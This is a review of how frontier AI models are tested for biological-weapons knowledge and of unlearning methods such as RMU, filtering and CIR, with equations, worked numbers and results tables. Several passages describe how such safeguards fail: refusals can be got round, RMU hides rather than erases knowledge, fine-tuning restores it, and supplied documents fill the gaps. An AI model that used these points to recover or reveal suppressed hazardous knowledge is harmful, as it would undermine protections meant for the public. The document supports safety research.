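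Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that the overall percentage scores used in existing tests can hide dangerous capabilities. A model might fail 75% of a test and still be dangerous if its correct answers to the other 25% together explain how to complete one important task. They also think that WMDP pays too little attention to unskilled attackers, who are more likely than sophisticated ones to attempt an attack and have more to gain from AI. In their view, current tests also neglect non-biological matters such as planning and secrecy.

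Their alternative starts with broad categories of activity and divides them into elements, then tasks, then the questions an attacker might ask, and finally the exact prompts for a model. Evaluators can then see which tasks a model would help with. The aim is to use only prompts that ordinary search tools can't answer, so that a good score would be some evidence of uplift. The first version covers only bacterial threats. Ackerman and colleagues also suggest that access to a model might make people more confident and so more likely to try, an effect that no knowledge test could detect. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were more confident throughout than those without it, and that both groups were overconfident.

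### How companies read the scores

xAI reports that Grok 4.5 scores 90.9% on WMDP-Bio and 65.5% on the VCT, almost three times the expert average. It calls the model's dual-use knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" and infers that the model would give limited practical help to someone who already has training. The model card gives no number for the threshold, so readers can't tell what score would have exceeded it. On WMDP-Bio there is hardly any room left above 90.9%. The card also reports no trial with human participants, and it doesn't say how much the model would help a beginner.

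xAI has better grounds for reassurance in a separate result. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests in an internal test. That is evidence about whether the model will share what it knows, which the WMDP-Bio score doesn't address.

Other companies have drawn different conclusions from evidence of this kind. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Epoch AI thought the evidence for that danger was weak but largely agreed with the decision. Meta compared CWM with open models that anyone could already download, instead of judging what its score meant in absolute terms. It found that CWM generally did no better and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. This is a reasonable way to use a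 rough test, provided the existing models are safe enough to serve as the standard.

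## How does RMU unlearning work, and what did it remove?

Most developers deal with dangerous questions by training a model to refuse them. The model keeps the knowledge, though, and Li and colleagues note that people find ways around refusals. The researchers developed RMU so that a model would have no useful information to give even when its refusals failed.

Li and colleagues intended unlearning for companies that run models on their own servers and sell access, which can apply it as the last step before customers use the model. A vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as an attacker, so Li and colleagues suggest giving vetted users access to the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the gain in safety would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. They were more confident about biology, where they think some knowledge, such as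 the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive use.

Earlier unlearning research mostly aimed to delete particular records for privacy, but Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole subject. They therefore trained the model on scientific papers and held out the WMDP-Bio questions to test whether the forgetting extended beyond the training texts.

### The algorithm

RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers while it reads a text. It starts with two copies of the model, one that stays frozen and one that training will change. The software picks a random list of numbers, u, scales it to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. Training then reduces the sum of two penalties, which the software averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text:

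- forget loss = average of ‖a − c·u‖² over hazardous text
- retain loss = average of ‖a − a₀‖² over ordinary text
- total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here a is the activation at a token in the model being trained, a₀ is the frozen model's activation at the same token, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α sets how much weight to give to keeping activations on ordinary text close to the frozen model's.

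Suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of thousands. On a hazardous token it is (1, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 6.5. The target is 6.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 5.2), and the squared distance is (1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 10.24 = 18.65. Training changes the model's weights to bring the activation closer to the target, which is almost three times as long as the original.

Suppose those changes also move an activation on ordinary text from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). The squared distance is only 0.01, but it is multiplied by α, which was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so it adds 12 to the total loss. Training therefore favours changes that alter activations on hazardous text but barely move those on ordinary text.

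RMU measures both losses at a single, fairly early layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral, and layer 15 in Yi-34B). It changes weights only in that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. Within those layers it changes only the parts called MLPs, where Li and colleagues believe the model's knowledge is stored. A run takes at most 500 updates. The settings vary a lot between models; for example, c was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two.

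RMU's target direction has no meaning. The earlier method, CUT, steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked by making the activations larger, which seems to leave later layers unable to process them. The direction didn't matter, so they replaced it with a random one, and the simpler method worked equally well.

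### Which texts to forget and which to keep

The biology forget set consists of 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including those the question writers had used. Li and colleagues also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. Training on similar material tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

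This choice gave RMU little information about which biology to remove and which to keep. The forget set contains much harmless virology, since any paper on a dual-use topic also explains ordinary facts, and few of the Wikipedia articles would train the model to keep those facts.

### The results in 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models and compared it with three older methods on the smallest. LLMU trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. In the table, MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's ratings of conversational answers from 1 to 10, and the other figures are percentages.

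| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU overall | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 7.10 |
| Zephyr-7B with LLMU | 59.5 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 40.3 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 5.48 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 7.65 |
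| Yi-34B with RMU | 30.7 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral | 74.8 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral with RMU | 34.0 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 8.17 |

RMU lowered all three models' scores on WMDP-Bio to between 30% and 34%, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by one or two points. LLMU, an older method, lowered the biology score by only four points and left a model that could hardly hold a conversation. The comparison with two other older methods, SCRUB and SSD, may be somewhat unfair because they were designed for image classifiers, and SCRUB is known to do badly without most of the original training data on the topic. Still, none of the three came close to RMU at both lowering the biology score and preserving the model's other abilities.

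The damage was also fairly specific. Zephyr-7B's score on the chemistry part of WMDP, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8%.

### Damage to related subjects

MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and a model that is safe to release should be able to answer them. After RMU, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored close to chance on them. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this drop because virology is only one of 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr-7B's 26.5-point drop in virology would lower the overall score by less than half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much.

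RMU can also damage related knowledge in subjects other than biology. Using it to remove law from Zephyr-7B lowered the model's score on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score less, from 45.6% to 41.2%.

MMLU has too few subjects close to the hazardous ones to show how far such damage spreads. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a test to measure this in *RippleBench*. They reduced the WMDP-Bio questions to 584 topics and collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles for each, ranging from close relatives of the topic, through general subjects such as herd immunity, to articles with no real connection. An AI model then wrote five questions about each article, producing almost 353,000 different questions.

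Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama-3-8B. Every method reduced accuracy most on the topics nearest the target and less on more distant ones, though even the distant topics lost some accuracy. With RMU, accuracy kept falling as training continued, while with another method, ELM, it dropped early and then partly recovered. The pattern of damage was much the same when they applied a method to a different base model, so it seems to come mainly from the method.

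They also found that the models did much better on questions about closely related topics than on WMDP-Bio itself. They think the methods suppress particular questions more than the underlying concepts, so a low WMDP-Bio score can give the false impression that a model has lost a whole topic. This is a reasonable worry, but the comparison can't settle it. Their questions come from encyclopedia articles, and many are probably easier than the specialised ones in WMDP-Bio. Members of the public with no reference material got 48% right on a sample chosen to be easy. Much of the encyclopedia material on related topics is also harmless, and a good unlearning method would preserve it. A high score on these questions could mean that RMU missed dangerous knowledge or that it correctly preserved ordinary knowledge.

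### Was the knowledge erased?

A model that scores near chance may have lost the knowledge, or it may still contain it in a form it can't use. Li and colleagues checked for remaining knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers meant to predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so the team concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the knowledge.

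However, a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way, and other evidence suggests that RMU hides knowledge rather than removing it. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In their cybersecurity test, further training restored the score. They did not aim to prevent this, since a company that keeps its model private can control what happens to it after unlearning. But RMU therefore offers little lasting protection for models that anyone can download and modify.

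After RMU, all three models scored well below the 46% achieved by always choosing the longest answer. They seem to have lost the ability to use cues in the answer options as well as their knowledge of the facts, which suggests that RMU disrupted their ability to process any text on the topic.

This inference depends on how well a model that lacked only this knowledge would do. Not every model uses answer length as a cue, and some cues require a general familiarity with biology that RMU may also have removed. A better comparison would be with models that never learned the subject.

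### Models that never learned the topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained such models on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of Zephyr-7B. For the filtered versions, they used an AI model to extract specialised terms from the papers in the WMDP forget set, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They then flagged any document containing at least two of those terms.

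The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second AI model reviewed the flagged documents and put back the ones that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed to about 5%. On a set of labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target topics, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

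| Training data | WMDP-Bio | Verified Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance on the Cloze version, which never shows the options together, so they seem to have had little of the relevant knowledge. They still scored about 40% on the full test, presumably with help from the options. The models treated with RMU scored six to ten points lower than that. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different models with different training, but it supports the view that RMU leaves a model worse at these questions than one that simply lacks the knowledge.

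O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much further training as earlier safeguards applied after training. This makes sense if those safeguards leave most of the knowledge in place, while a filtered model would have to learn the subject from the beginning. But developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't repair an existing model, whereas RMU can do so with only a few hundred updates.

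The experiment probably makes filtering look more effective than it is. The blocklist came from the same papers as the test questions, so the filter was especially well suited to the test. The models were also weak, even without filtering, and a stronger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts in training. A filtered model connected to a search tool could therefore look up the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same tool could look up the information directly, so the model would add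 less uplift. They also see a possible benefit, since a company could give trusted researchers a model connected to a restricted library and give everyone else the same model without the library.

The results were different for Circuit Breaking, a method related to RMU that also disturbs a model's activations on unwanted text. Models treated with it mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering offset some of each method's weaknesses, but no combination withstood everything the team tried. The team did not test RMU this way. Since RMU disrupts activations on any text about the topic, it would probably also interfere with reading a supplied passage. This would be an advantage over filtering for a company worried about search tools, but it would make the model useless to a student who wanted help with a virology paper.

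### More selective unlearning

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning fails because it changes parts of the model that many facts share. When they made a small model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris, its recall that the capital of Spain is Madrid fell 84% as much. Much of the change affected whatever the two sentences had in common.

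Their method, CIR, removes the common part before each update. Suppose the activation for a fact is (5, 1), where the first number is large for nearly every text and the second is specific to this fact. CIR sets the first number to zero and calculates the update from (0, 1). In practice, it identifies the most common patterns statistically and removes a few dozen of them. It does the same with the gradients, the signals that determine which way training changes the weights.

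Sondej and Yang stopped training as soon as the model's error on ordinary text rose by 0.1%, because they found that forgetting lasted when achieved within this limit but usually didn't beyond it. They report that their method, CIR, caused a lasting fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy 80 times as large as the best alternative did, although they allowed the alternative to do 30 times as much general damage. The ratio of 80 is so large mainly because the alternative had little lasting effect. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points, from a perfect score to guessing, so the alternative's lasting effect must have been less than one point.

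The test was also narrower than the one for RMU. It started with 144 biology questions with short answers that the model tended to know, and the final results use 112 of them. The forget set consisted of sentences restating the tested facts, so the experiment shows that CIR can durably remove chosen facts, but not that it can remove a subject. Sondej and Yang say that real protection would require unlearning far more facts, and that experts would have to write the training texts and keep them private. They didn't compare CIR with RMU.

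### RMU and its successors in 2026

RMU has since become a standard baseline for unlearning methods, but it has proved less dependable than the 2024 results suggested. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested it on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They adjusted the WMDP and MMLU results for guessing, then multiplied the share of WMDP forgotten by the share of MMLU kept to get a single score. On this scale, the 2024 biology results for Zephyr-7B work out to about 0.21 before RMU and 0.39 after it.

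| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU made a clear difference only on Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. Adaptive RMU, which adjusts c during training, did little better. The cosine variant, which Atil and colleagues designed themselves, compares only the directions of activations and adjusts α during training. It scored best on three models but zero on Llama-3.1-8B, most likely because it destroyed the model's general knowledge.

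Poor settings may explain some of these failures. Atil and colleagues found that the best value of α varied substantially between models, and they had limited computing power. Even so, a developer can't assume RMU will work on a new model without carefully searching for settings and checking the results.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports that a rival method, UUE, lowered WMDP-Bio scores on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B further than RMU did and kept slightly more general knowledge, though both models still lost some. UUE used the original kind of forget set, made up of papers and documents. *EvoMU* (2026) used the WMDP-Bio questions themselves. A low score after training on the test questions is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the model may have lost the ability to answer those questions but kept the rest of what it knew about the subject.

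Mixtral and Yi-34B, the largest models in these RMU experiments, came out in 2023. No one appears to have published a test of RMU on a current frontier model, so it is unknown whether RMU would work on one or how much useful biology knowledge the model would lose.
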